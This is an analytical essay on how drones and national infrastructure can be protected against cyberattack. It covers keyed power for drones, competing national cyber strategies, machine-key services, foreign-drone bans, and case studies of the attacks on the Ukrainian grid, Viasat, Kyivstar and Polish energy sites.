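A stolen drone does not stop when the power does, because it has a battery. With 100 watt-hours left, a drone that uses 200 watts can fly for half an hour. At 15 metres per second it covers 27 km, which is enough to reach a landing place behind enemy lines or, if it is armed, a target. The owner could fit a smaller battery, but the drone needs a reserve in case the beam fails. If it uses power $P$, flies at speed $v$ and may be a distance $d$ from a safe landing site, it has to carry at least

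$$ E = \frac{P\,d}{v}. $$

If a drone keeps enough energy in reserve to fly 10 km home, a hijacker can use that energy to fly it 10 km in any other direction, including to an enemy.

The proposal works better against long thefts. A hijacker could use a surveillance drone for weeks if it kept receiving beamed power, but without new energy he gets at most $E/P$, perhaps an hour. Warehouse robots and small ground sensors might be even better candidates because they store little energy and work close to a transmitter. Keyed power would hardly affect one-way attack drones, which need only the charge their owner gives them before launch. Such drones make up a large part of those used in Ukraine.

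Once the enemy has a machine on the ground, he can power it from another source. Soldiers in Ukraine already rebuild captured drones, and connecting a new battery is one of the easier repairs. The designer could put a chip between the battery and the motors that blocks current until it receives a key. This would delay someone who only wants to fly the drone away, but a workshop can replace the chip or move the motors to another frame. Some long-endurance drones, including the K1000ULE, can also draw on solar cells. A square metre of cells with an efficiency of 20% produces about 200 watts in full sunlight, and the owner can't cut off that supply.

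If the keyed power comes from a coil, the thief may not need another source. The retuning attacks show that a receiver with two capacitors and a switch can take most of the power an authorised receiver would. The thief would have to bring the machine within centimetres of the owner's transmitter, which is unlikely on a guarded base but quite possible on a public charging road.

A hijacker who takes over the drone's software can get around keyed power even more easily, because he can leave the authorised receiver in place. The drone still holds its power key and answers the transmitter correctly. The key authenticates the receiver but not the source of the drone's orders. Keyed power would therefore not have stopped the attackers who hijacked DARPA's quadcopter through its camera, since nothing they did involved the charging circuit.

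The owner can partly close this gap by attaching conditions to the power. The transmitter could require a fresh attestation before each charge, but checking the drone's behaviour would be more useful, because attestation misses an intruder who exploits a flaw in genuine software. A drone that left its assigned area or ignored an order to return would get no more energy. Once the owner knew about the hijacking, he could cut off the power without the drone's cooperation.

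Laser charging may help to detect GPS spoofing. To keep a narrow beam on the drone, the transmitter has to know the drone's true direction very accurately, which it can do without GPS. It can compare that direction with the position the drone reports. If a spoofer has shifted the drone 200 metres sideways at a distance of 5 km, the two will disagree by more than 2 degrees, which is easy to measure. The power station could then warn the operator or the drone. This would detect some misdirection as well as takeover, but only where the station has a clear view of the drone, and nobody seems to have demonstrated it as a security measure.

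The owner has to weigh these benefits against the risk of losing the transmitter. If a laser puts 800 watts into a drone's battery and each drone uses 200 watts, one laser can keep four drones in the air by charging them in turn, ignoring losses and aiming time. An enemy can then end all four missions by destroying the laser, cutting its electricity or covering it with smoke, instead of attacking four moving drones. A high-power laser station is also expensive, hard to hide and probably hard to replace near the front.

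An attacker who broke into the computer that issues power keys could also revoke them all, which would deny the owner use of the whole fleet without giving the attacker command of any drone. A drone that disables itself when it detects tampering poses a similar danger, but here one intrusion could affect every machine at once. An owner who wants to use power as a means of control should therefore keep some transmitters that can work without the central computer, and enough reserve power for every drone to land safely, although both precautions also help a thief.

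Nobody appears to have tested keyed power on an autonomous weapon. The energy-encryption experiments used coils on a bench, and the applications they simulated were mostly electric cars. The laser trials sent power to intended receivers. A useful test would give a red team control of the software of a drone that depends on keyed power, and then physical possession of the drone, and measure how far and how long the team could operate it after the owner revoked the key. The owner would also have to run a fleet of these drones with its transmitters under attack, to measure how many missions it would lose by depending on keyed power.

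## Competing plans for defence under constant cyberattack

Most of a drone's defences depend on systems outside it. The ground station needs electricity, the service that issues keys needs a network, and many clocks need a satellite signal. A country under constant cyberattack would have to keep all of these running, along with its hospitals and water pumps. Strategists have proposed four ways to cope: recover quickly from attacks, deter them by threatening retaliation, disrupt them by working constantly inside the attackers' networks, or agree with other states to leave certain targets alone. A country can combine these approaches, but they compete for money and skilled people, and their supporters disagree about which should come first.

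### Resilience

A government that puts resilience first assumes that some attacks will succeed, and spends on backups, repair crews and practice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance of this kind on 1 October 2026. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the guidance covers how to respond immediately to a highly disruptive attack, restore a bare minimum of operations, and rebuild over the longer term. These preparations also help after a storm or a faulty update, and they work even if nobody identifies the attacker.

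Critics object that resilience leaves the initiative with the attacker, who loses little by failing and can try again. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Michael Fischerkeller, a defence researcher, and Richard Harknett, a former scholar-in-residence at the US military's Cyber Command, call better defence essential but not sufficient. A defender who stops 99% of 1,000 attempts still suffers ten successful attacks.

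A supporter of resilience can reply that the cost of each successful attack matters as much as the number of them. If faster recovery cuts the average loss from £10 million to £1 million, it saves as much as preventing nine of the ten attacks. An attacker who gains less also has less reason to try. This argument does not apply to espionage, because restoring a system does not take back copied files.

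### Deterrence

The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an action by making them believe that it will cost them more than they gain. If an attacker expects to gain $B$, and retaliation would cost him $C$, the threat works when he puts the probability of retaliation, $p$, high enough that

$$ pC > B. $$

A threatened penalty of $50 million will deter an attack worth $10 million only if the attacker believes there is at least a 20% chance that the victim will identify him and retaliate. A government that relies on deterrence therefore has to build teams that can trace attacks, prepare a range of responses, and convince others that it will use them. The US cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 takes this approach in part. TechRadar's *American power will finally stand up in cyberspace* quotes the strategy's warning that "We will not confine our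 responses to the 'cyber' realm".

The threat is hard to believe if the country has ignored earlier attacks, and each unanswered attack lowers $p$. The Cipher Brief (2026) objects that Russia and China have repeatedly targeted American critical infrastructure without a meaningful response, and that the new strategy does not even identify them as the most aggressive adversaries.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that it fails against small attacks but works against large ones. *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (2022) treats such thresholds as one of the main issues in the debate. A state that killed thousands of people with a cyberattack would have to expect a military response, and no state has done this. The argument is plausible, but the absence of such attacks is weak evidence for it, because the states able to carry them out may have had no reason to.

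### Persistent engagement

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Harknett and Fischerkeller rejected deterrence as the central strategy. They argued that networks keep adversaries in constant contact, so a state that issues threats and waits will keep losing ground. Emily Goldman later joined them to develop this into a general theory. They propose persistent engagement. The research institute IDA, which published a summary of the 2017 paper, describes this as using cyber operations rather than threats of force to gain a continuous advantage.

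Cyber Command adopted much of this. AFCEA, a military communications association, quotes the command's aim to "defend forward as close as possible to the origin of adversary activity". Its operators enter adversaries' networks, watch them prepare their tools, and sometimes disable the servers they need. At an ally's invitation, the operators also "hunt forward", which means searching the ally's networks for intruders. This work requires a large permanent staff, a supply of ways into foreign systems, and legal authority to act quickly.

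The evidence that persistent engagement works comes mostly from its practitioners and supporters. The Strategist reports that American officials said their operations had stopped Russian disruption of the 2018 congressional election. NSI (2023), in slides that argue for the strategy, credits a hunt-forward mission with improving the defence of a friendly country's network without the adversary's knowledge. Outsiders cannot check either claim. Soesanto, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, complains that a lack of access to operational data has held back most thinking about cyber deterrence, though he exempts persistent engagement from this criticism.

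Constant operations could also make things worse. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, expects them to provoke new forms of retaliation and speed up the spread of offensive tools. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used one such tool, a Windows exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. To keep such an exploit useful, an agency has to leave the flaw unrepaired in its own country's computers too.

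Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that states already compete in cyberspace and tacitly keep that competition below the level of armed attack, so being active need not lead to war. The record mostly supports them, since cyber operations have rarely caused open fighting. But an operator found inside a foreign electricity company's network can't easily prove that he was only observing.

The remaining dispute between persistence and deterrence is over which should get priority. The Strategist calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023) wrote to a military journal to clear up confusion about how the two fit together, and Fischerkeller, in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, wants defence, persistence and deterrence to act together.

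### Agreed limits on targets

States could instead promise to leave certain systems alone. In 2015, UN members endorsed voluntary norms that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams. Making these norms work would require hotlines, agreed lists of protected services, and investigators whom both sides trust.

The main difficulty with a cyber arms agreement is verifying that states comply. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot search every computer for hidden access, and the access a spy uses to read files may also let him destroy them. A state can therefore sign an agreement while preparing to break it.

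Limits can still help without full verification. A rule gives other countries a shared reason to impose sanctions on whoever breaks it, and states whose own power grids are vulnerable have some interest in restraint. Rules about damage are also easier to enforce than rules about intrusion, because everyone can see that a hospital has stopped working, though investigators would still have to establish who was responsible.

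Resilience is the only one of the four plans that still works when the attacker is unknown, ignores threats and has signed no agreements. This makes it the most sensible foundation, with the other three used to reduce the number of attacks that systems have to withstand.

### What a country would build

Messages need several routes, such as buried fibre, microwave links and satellites, with different owners and equipment. Emergency services and power companies also need a simple fallback such as long-range radio, which can carry short orders without relying on a network.

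Position and time need sources other than GPS. A drone can use its camera and inertial sensors, but a mobile network has to keep its clocks together. Many 5G networks need each base station to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference. A clock with an error of one part in 100 billion drifts by

$$ 10^{-11} \times 86{,}400 \text{ s} \approx 0.86 \text{ microseconds} $$

a day, so it stays within the limit for less than two days. Ground-based radio transmitters or time signals sent over fibre can correct it for as long as they have power.

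Manual operation lets staff open valves and close switches when they can't trust the control computers. It requires paper diagrams, local controls and enough trained people. A company that has replaced its local crews with one remote control room may no longer have these.

Spare equipment matters most where replacements are slow to arrive. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and delivery can take two years or more. Standard designs make spares interchangeable, but they also let one flaw affect every unit.

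Keeping copies of data abroad protects records from an enemy who destroys or occupies the buildings at home. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre with legal protection similar to an embassy's. A live copy can reproduce an attacker's deletions within seconds, so a country also needs older copies that nobody can alter.

Emergency software repair requires the source code, the tools to build it, engineers who understand it and the key that signs updates. A government should arrange access to these in advance, in case a manufacturer is bankrupt or hostile. It should also install a repair on a few machines first, because a rushed repair can do widespread damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

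These services depend heavily on one another:

| Service | What it needs | Stopgap |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Electricity, accurate time | Batteries, generators, local clocks |
| Position and time | Satellites or ground transmitters, electricity | Local clocks, inertial sensors |
| Grid restart | Communications, trained staff, some stored energy | Separate radios, manual switching |
| Data copies abroad | International links, decryption keys | Portable drives |
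| Software repair | Signing keys, clean source code, communications | Delivery by hand |
| Shared warning | Communications, firms that report attacks | Radio and telephone lists |
| Machine keys | Electricity, communications, accurate time | Certificates valid for several days |

The most dangerous dependency is circular, because restarting the electricity grid relies on equipment that itself needs electricity. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps and controls, so after a total blackout engineers begin with the few stations that can start from a battery or a diesel generator. They use these to energise a line to the next station. They then reconnect customers in small blocks, to keep supply and demand in balance, and gradually join the restored areas together. People at different sites have to talk throughout, but their phones also need electricity. If mobile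 masts have batteries for four hours and the restart takes 24, engineers will have to do most of the work without mobile phones. The grid company therefore needs its own radios, with enough stored power to last the whole restart.

### One fault that breaks two links

Suppose a control room has two links to a substation, and each is down 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down

$$ 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\% $$

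of the time, or about 22 hours a year. Now suppose that one percentage point of each link's 5% comes from a shared fault, such as a power supply that feeds both. The other causes must then have a probability $q$ that satisfies

$$ 1 - (1-0.01)(1-q) = 0.05, $$

which gives $q \approx 4.04\%$. Both links are down whenever the shared fault occurs, and also when the separate causes coincide:

$$ 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0404^2 \approx 1.16\%. $$

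That is about 1.2% of the year, or 102 hours, nearly five times as long as before, although neither link has become less reliable by itself.

A third link that shares the same fault would only reduce the figure to about 1.01%. Halving the shared fault to 0.5%, with each link still failing 5% of the time, would reduce it to about 0.70% without adding a link. The owner should therefore look for shared parts before buying more backups. An intelligent enemy will look for them too, so the shared fault may happen much more often under attack than it has in the past.

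Shared parts are easy to overlook. In July 2022 a faulty change to the core network of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off millions of customers and disrupted card payments across the country. Its engineers struggled to repair the fault because the network they used to manage the equipment depended on the same core.

### Issuing and revoking machine keys

A national key service would vouch for machines roughly as a passport office vouches for people. A drone generates a private key inside its secure chip and sends the service the matching public key. The service checks who owns the drone and signs a certificate, a short file containing the drone's public key, identity and permissions, and the certificate's expiry date. Any ground station that has the service's own public key can then check the certificate without contacting anyone.

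The service should keep its most important key, the root key, on a computer with no network connection, and use that key only to certify several issuing servers. If an enemy captures one of these servers, the service can revoke its certificate and certify another.

Since a jammed machine may miss a revocation, the service also has to choose how soon certificates expire. If each certificate lasts for a time $T$ and drones renew theirs at intervals of $r$, a thief can use a stolen key for at most $T$ after the service stops renewing its certificate. If the service goes down, drones can keep working for at least $T-r$. One-day certificates renewed every six hours stop the thief within a day but allow only 18 hours for repairs. Seven-day certificates renewed daily allow six days for repairs but let the thief use the key for up to seven. A country that expects long outages should probably accept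 the longer period, at least for unarmed machines.

The service would be an obvious target. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and the Dutch government had to replace the certificates that its own public services used. Running several key services would reduce dependence on any one, but if every machine trusted all of them, an intruder who broke into one could forge any machine's identity. Each service should therefore be able to certify only certain machines, such as railway drones or power equipment.

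### Approved drones and banned drones

A valid certificate does not protect a drone if the manufacturer built in a backdoor for taking control of it. Governments have tried to reduce this risk by controlling where drones come from. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit began its Blue UAS list of approved drones in 2020, after Congress barred the department from using certain foreign models. The list started with a handful of drones for military use and has since become much broader.

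The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the United States, went much further on 22 December 2025. It added all foreign-made drones and critical components to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Listed equipment can't get the FCC authorisation that companies need to import or sell new models. The law firm Pillsbury calls this the first entry to ban a whole category, and notes that it also covers products from American-owned factories abroad. People can still fly drones they already own, and shops can still sell models the FCC approved earlier.

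In January 2026, the FCC exempted drones on the Blue UAS list and drones that count as domestic products. Mondaq's *The Federal Communications Commission Bans Foreign-Made Drones And Drone Components* says that domestic products must be made in the United States, with domestic components making up more than 65% of the cost. The FCC extended both exemptions to 1 January 2028 (FCC, 2026). Other manufacturers can apply for individual approval, and by July 2026 the FCC listed 15 companies that had it. Their approvals last only while they follow a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* notes that the FCC has no discretion over these approvals, which the War and Homeland Security departments grant.

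In principle, a manufacturer that signs a drone's updates can change its software, and a government may be able to compel it to help. Unitree's flaws show how many machines one supplier's mistake can expose, though they are not evidence of sabotage. The published evidence for banning every foreign drone is much weaker. According to Mondaq's *FCC Covered List Expansions*, the official determination cites drug smuggling by drone, unidentified flights over military bases and dangers to crowds, but criminals could do all of these things with American drones.

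Thubron reports in *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US* that DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American market, complained that the government had released none of the information behind the decision. DJI sued in February 2026, arguing that the FCC had banned a whole category without individual findings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026). In a separate case over the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, an appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* that the appeals court told the lower court to reconsider because it had relied only on the unclassified record. The classified record may therefore contain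 stronger evidence.

Much of the burden falls on farmers, builders and emergency services, which lose access to new DJI models. Manufacturers have to trace their components and perhaps move factories. The ban also nearly created a security problem. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* explains that listing a product normally prohibits changes to it, which can include software updates. The FCC had to issue a waiver, which Steptoe says will let existing drones receive security fixes and other updates until at least January 2029.

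Security testing seems a better basis for trusting a drone than its country of origin. The Blue UAS list requires such testing, while the domestic exemption depends on where a company spends its money, even though the most dangerous part of a drone may be a cheap radio chip. An American drone with the same key in every unit would be as easy to attack as a Chinese one. If the rules leave buyers with only a few models, one flaw could also ground a larger share of the country's drones. A strict origin rule is easier to justify for drones that inspect power stations or serve the army than for those that photograph houses.

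The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products instead of banning those from particular countries. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of most hardware and software will have to assess their products' security risks and check components from outside suppliers, and importers will have to confirm that manufacturers have done so, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*. Products made exclusively for defence are exempt. The British government is considering a measure closer to the American approach, a ban on buying from risky vendors for essential services, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026).

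### Who pays and who is responsible

Private firms own much of the infrastructure, and they have too little reason to protect it. Suppose a blackout would cost a power company £5 million and its customers £100 million. A backup control system costs £1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a blackout by five percentage points. On average, it would save customers £5 million a year but the company only £250,000, so the company won't buy it. A government can require the company to buy the system, which usually raises customers' bills, or pay for it with taxes.

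The United States currently relies on voluntary action. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy favoured mandatory rules for critical infrastructure and more liability for software developers, but the 2026 strategy departs from both (Mayer Brown, 2026). The new strategy gives private firms a larger role, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that it promises them incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. A company that does so could be responsible for an attack on the wrong computer or for a foreign state's reaction. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* adds that staff losses at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, risk weakening basic defences.

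Under a 2022 American law, CISA's proposed rule would require operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and that CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the final version for White House review on 1 October. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Reports help the government warn others, but they don't fund backup equipment such as spare transformers.

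The EU imposes wider duties through its NIS2 directive. Vinge's *The Swedish Cybersecurity Act Autumn 2026* (2026) explains that Sweden's version, in force since January 2026, requires operators in 18 sectors to manage risks, plan for continuity, secure their suppliers and report significant incidents. Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) estimates that the Dutch version covers 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies, and describes cybersecurity as both a public and a private responsibility. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reports that Ireland faced a €2.8 million penalty and daily fines in August 2026 because it was nearly two years late in implementing the directive.

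Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in October 2026. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) says the bill would extend regulation to larger data centres, many outside IT contractors, and companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from household appliances. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of global turnover, according to Felix's *Building a resilient nation*. Operators would pay for most of this, including the supervision. ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* says regulators could recover their full costs.

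Public money is small by comparison. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, published on 3 December 2026, mentions £154 million in the Budget for cyber defences. That is about 1% of the £14.7 billion that the government thinks cyberattacks cost the economy each year. The same announcement sets out a plan to ban public bodies and infrastructure operators from paying ransoms, so that criminals gain nothing by attacking them. The plan aims to deter attacks by removing $B$ instead of raising $C$. According to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, security consultant Jen Ellis doubts that the ban will stop the attacks unless it is much broader. A hospital without working backups would also lose its last way to recover quickly, so the ban makes sense only if someone pays for the backups first.

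Operators can reasonably pay for ordinary security and for recovering their own systems. The state is better placed to fund things that no single firm would buy, such as ground-based time signals, stocks of transformers and a national key service. It will probably also have to bear the largest losses, because since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

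## What wars have shown about national infrastructure

Ukraine has had more practice than most countries at keeping services running under cyberattack. Since 2015, attackers whom Western governments link to Russia have cut off electricity there at least three times, disabled a satellite network on the morning of the invasion and shut down the largest phone company for days. In December 2025, attackers tried to damage energy sites in Poland. Essential services mostly came back within hours or days, because staff could operate equipment by hand, switch to another connection or restore a backup. Repairing the damaged systems often took much longer.

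### Attacks on the Ukrainian grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened the breakers (large switches that disconnect power lines) at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a study from an American industrial security programme. The attackers had probably entered the companies' networks through deceptive emails, and their preparations went back to May 2014. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, says they operated the breakers remotely with legitimate credentials. An intruder inside a ground station could exploit the same weakness, because every command would look genuine.

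The companies restored power by switching to manual operation, according to SANS, a training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's warning centre. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. SecurityWeek puts the longest outages at six hours. The control systems took longer to recover, and Claims Journal (2016) reports that the affected sites still ran "under constrained operations" more than two months later. A distributor without local crews would have had a much longer blackout.

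The attack was also an early setback for the voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure, which the UN General Assembly endorsed the same day. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers for the blackout, as CISA noted in a 2021 update to its alert.

A year later, attackers hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, says the city lost about 200 megawatts, a fifth of its consumption, for one hour. People had operated the breakers in 2015, but this time a program called Industroyer, or CRASHOVERRIDE, sent the commands itself. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the program could have done.

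The attackers may have wanted to cause much more than an hour's blackout. According to Dragos, an industrial security company, their program also tried to disable protective relays, which detect dangerous currents and disconnect equipment before it is damaged. This part of the attack failed. If it had worked, engineers might have restored power by hand, as they did successfully in 2015, without knowing that the protection was gone. A fault could then have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. Dragos inferred this plan from the attackers' code, so it is hard to confirm, but it is still a good reason for crews to check the relays before closing any breakers.

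In October 2022, hackers from Russian military intelligence tripped a substation's breakers and caused another power cut during a wave of missile strikes, the security company Mandiant reported in November 2023. The missiles were also damaging the grid, so it is hard to tell how much the hacking added to the disruption.

### The Viasat modems

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled much of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2022) reports that American, EU and British officials blamed Russia. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network that managed customers' modems. They then sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once. The commands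 overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so they could no longer connect.

Viasat says the network was fully stable within several days, but tens of thousands of modems had dropped off it. The company sent nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) quotes Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency as saying that the damaged modems "had to go back to the factory", while Viasat says a factory reset could fully restore them. These accounts are closer than they sound, because Viasat could repair some modems over the air, but a modem that couldn't connect couldn't download a repair, and shipping a new one was often quicker.

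Most of the affected customers were outside Ukraine. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The turbines kept running automatically. Grid operators could still limit the turbines' output through separate links, according to EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Power Technology reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because of these links.

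Enercon's repair took much longer than Viasat's. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that on 22 March, nearly four weeks after the attack, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were not. (The headline is misleading, since nobody had captured the turbines.) Enercon replaced modems or switched to the mobile network, and had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April. Many of the wind farms had no backup link for monitoring and maintenance, and Enercon then began to offer one.

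The attack's effect on the Ukrainian army is less clear. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, called it "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many reporters took this to mean military communications. He later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the army mainly used landlines, with satellite only as a backup, so its forces could still coordinate.

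Critics replied that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. That objection is reasonable, but Zero Day also quotes someone who had worked with the army as saying that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much. Viasat said the attack spared government users, but its statement covers only those the company managed directly. Contracts that Reuters examined show that Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT. The army therefore probably lost something useful, but the public evidence doesn't show that the loss changed any battle.

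### Kyivstar

At around 5 a.m. on 12 December 2023, attackers began wiping the computers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, which has about 24 million users. Its chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said in The Record's *CEO of Ukraine's largest telecom operator describes Russian cyberattack* that the attackers had probably compromised one employee's account and moved from there to accounts with administrator rights. These gave them control of the central directory that determines who may use which computer.

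Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), said the attackers had been in the network since at least May. Komarov said the company's defences could not recognise the new wiping program. That explains why the defences failed on the last morning of the attack, but not why nobody noticed the intruders for seven months.

Phones went dead across the country, cash machines stopped working, and air-raid sirens failed in some regions. Vitiuk told Reuters that the attack had no big impact on the armed forces, which used other systems (Insurance Journal, 2024). The SSU had a reason to play down the damage. But Vitiuk also said that Russia did not combine the attack with a major missile strike, during which failed sirens would have done the most harm.

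SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry body, reports that Kyivstar restored voice calls after two days. Within four days of the attack, mobile internet was back and more than 95% of the base stations in Ukrainian-held territory were working. Komarov announced full restoration on 20 December, with international roaming the last service to return, according to UNN's *Kyivstar has fully restored all its services*. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Cyber attack destroys about 40% of Kyivstar's infrastructure*, he credited the recovery to daily backups and the work of a thousand employees. VEON, Kyivstar's parent company, estimates in *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack* that compensating customers with free services cost it about $95 million in revenue, or roughly $4 per user.

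The attackers had planned a second wave against physical equipment, which Komarov said could have damaged nearly 100,000 base transceiver stations. Technicians would have had to repair each one on site, and the network would have been down for months. Komarov said the second wave failed because Kyivstar disconnected the equipment quickly, the two waves interfered with each other, and the attackers had not allowed for the variety of manufacturers. Only the quick disconnection was a deliberate defence against this attack. Equipment from several manufacturers makes spares harder to stock, but at Kyivstar it helped to stop the second wave.

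Komarov also told Interfax-Ukraine that dividing the network into segments had worked well. But Kyivstar had spread only its physical equipment around the country. It had not separated its virtual network, the software that runs the service, in the same way, so distance gave the software little protection from someone with an administrator's password.

### The Polish energy sites

On the morning of 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a national response team, compares the attacks to arson.

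The farms' remote-access devices were open to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Once inside, the attackers found controllers that still had their default passwords. On the most common model, they installed firmware with 240 invalid bytes where the program starts, which made the controllers restart endlessly. Some controllers could have checked the firmware's signature, but nobody had turned that feature on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass the check anyway.

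The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska says even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. Many small generators are easier to do without than one big power station, although these farms shared the same weak passwords.

At the large heating plant, the attackers launched a program to destroy the data on the company's computers. Security software raised an alarm when the program began to change decoy files that the software had placed there. The software stopped the program, which was already running on more than 100 machines, and blocked a modified version later that day. There had been signs of intruders since March, but investigators could not confirm that they were the same people.

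CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a third target that came to light later, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers got in through a wind farm whose only connection to the plant was that both used the grid company's private mobile data network. The network wrongly allowed any device to contact any other. From the wind farm's mobile router, the attackers scanned the network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. They used that controller to get into the plant's control systems.

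Substations often have a router like this as a backup link, and in this case attackers also used it to get in. CERT Polska advises companies that can't control the configuration of such a private network to trust it no more than the internet.

At about 7 a.m. the attackers stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. About half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading backups of the control programs, and customers never lost heat. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10, so they might have been able to undo the repairs. The reset erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder. Resetting was probably the right choice in December, but an operator can avoid having to choose between restoring service quickly and keeping its logs by sending copies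 of them to another computer.

CERT Polska traced the December attacks to a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). Analysts generally link both groups to the Russian state, so the disagreement matters more for deciding which unit to sanction than for deciding whether to hold Russia responsible. Either way, Poland's NATO membership did not deter the attacks.

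### Government data and spare networks

Ukraine's government also had to protect its records from missiles. Its rules had kept most state data on servers inside the country. Parliament relaxed these rules a week before the invasion, and ministries began copying their registers to foreign cloud services, mainly Amazon's and Microsoft's. Microsoft later said an early Russian cruise missile had hit a government data centre.

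Amazon sent portable storage devices into Ukraine through Poland, and by the end of 2022 it had helped to move about 10 petabytes of data. Sending that much over a dedicated line of 10 gigabits a second would take

$$ \frac{10^{16}\ \text{bytes} \times 8}{10^{10}\ \text{bits/s}} = 8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 93\ \text{days}, $$

which a country under bombardment may not have. Changing the law, choosing a provider and testing the copies also take time, so a government should do all this in peacetime, as Estonia did.

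Data stored in foreign data centres is out of reach of most missiles, but an attacker with a stolen password can get to it from anywhere. The attackers in the Polish case used passwords from their victims' computers to get into Microsoft's cloud services, where they downloaded emails and files about industrial control systems. An intruder with enough access rights could also have deleted data, so copies that cannot be altered are still necessary.

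Ukraine's phone companies used their networks as backups for one another. TeleGeography's *Ukrainian Telcos* reports that the three main mobile operators opened free roaming between them on 7 March 2022, eleven days after the invasion began. The regulator had told them to do it, according to Data Center Knowledge, and they also shared equipment. Mobile World Live reports that they later cooperated at more than 4,000 sites to keep people connected during power cuts.

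Roaming works well when a bomb destroys a mast, but it was a poor defence against the Kyivstar attack. A network normally has to check with a visitor's own operator before connecting the visitor's phone, and the attackers had erased Kyivstar's customer database. People queued to buy SIM cards from its competitors instead. A new card would not have helped the about 1.1 million Ukrainians who live where Kyivstar is the only provider. The SSU says the other operators might not have withstood a longer overload, which suggests that their spare capacity was enough for days but perhaps not for months.

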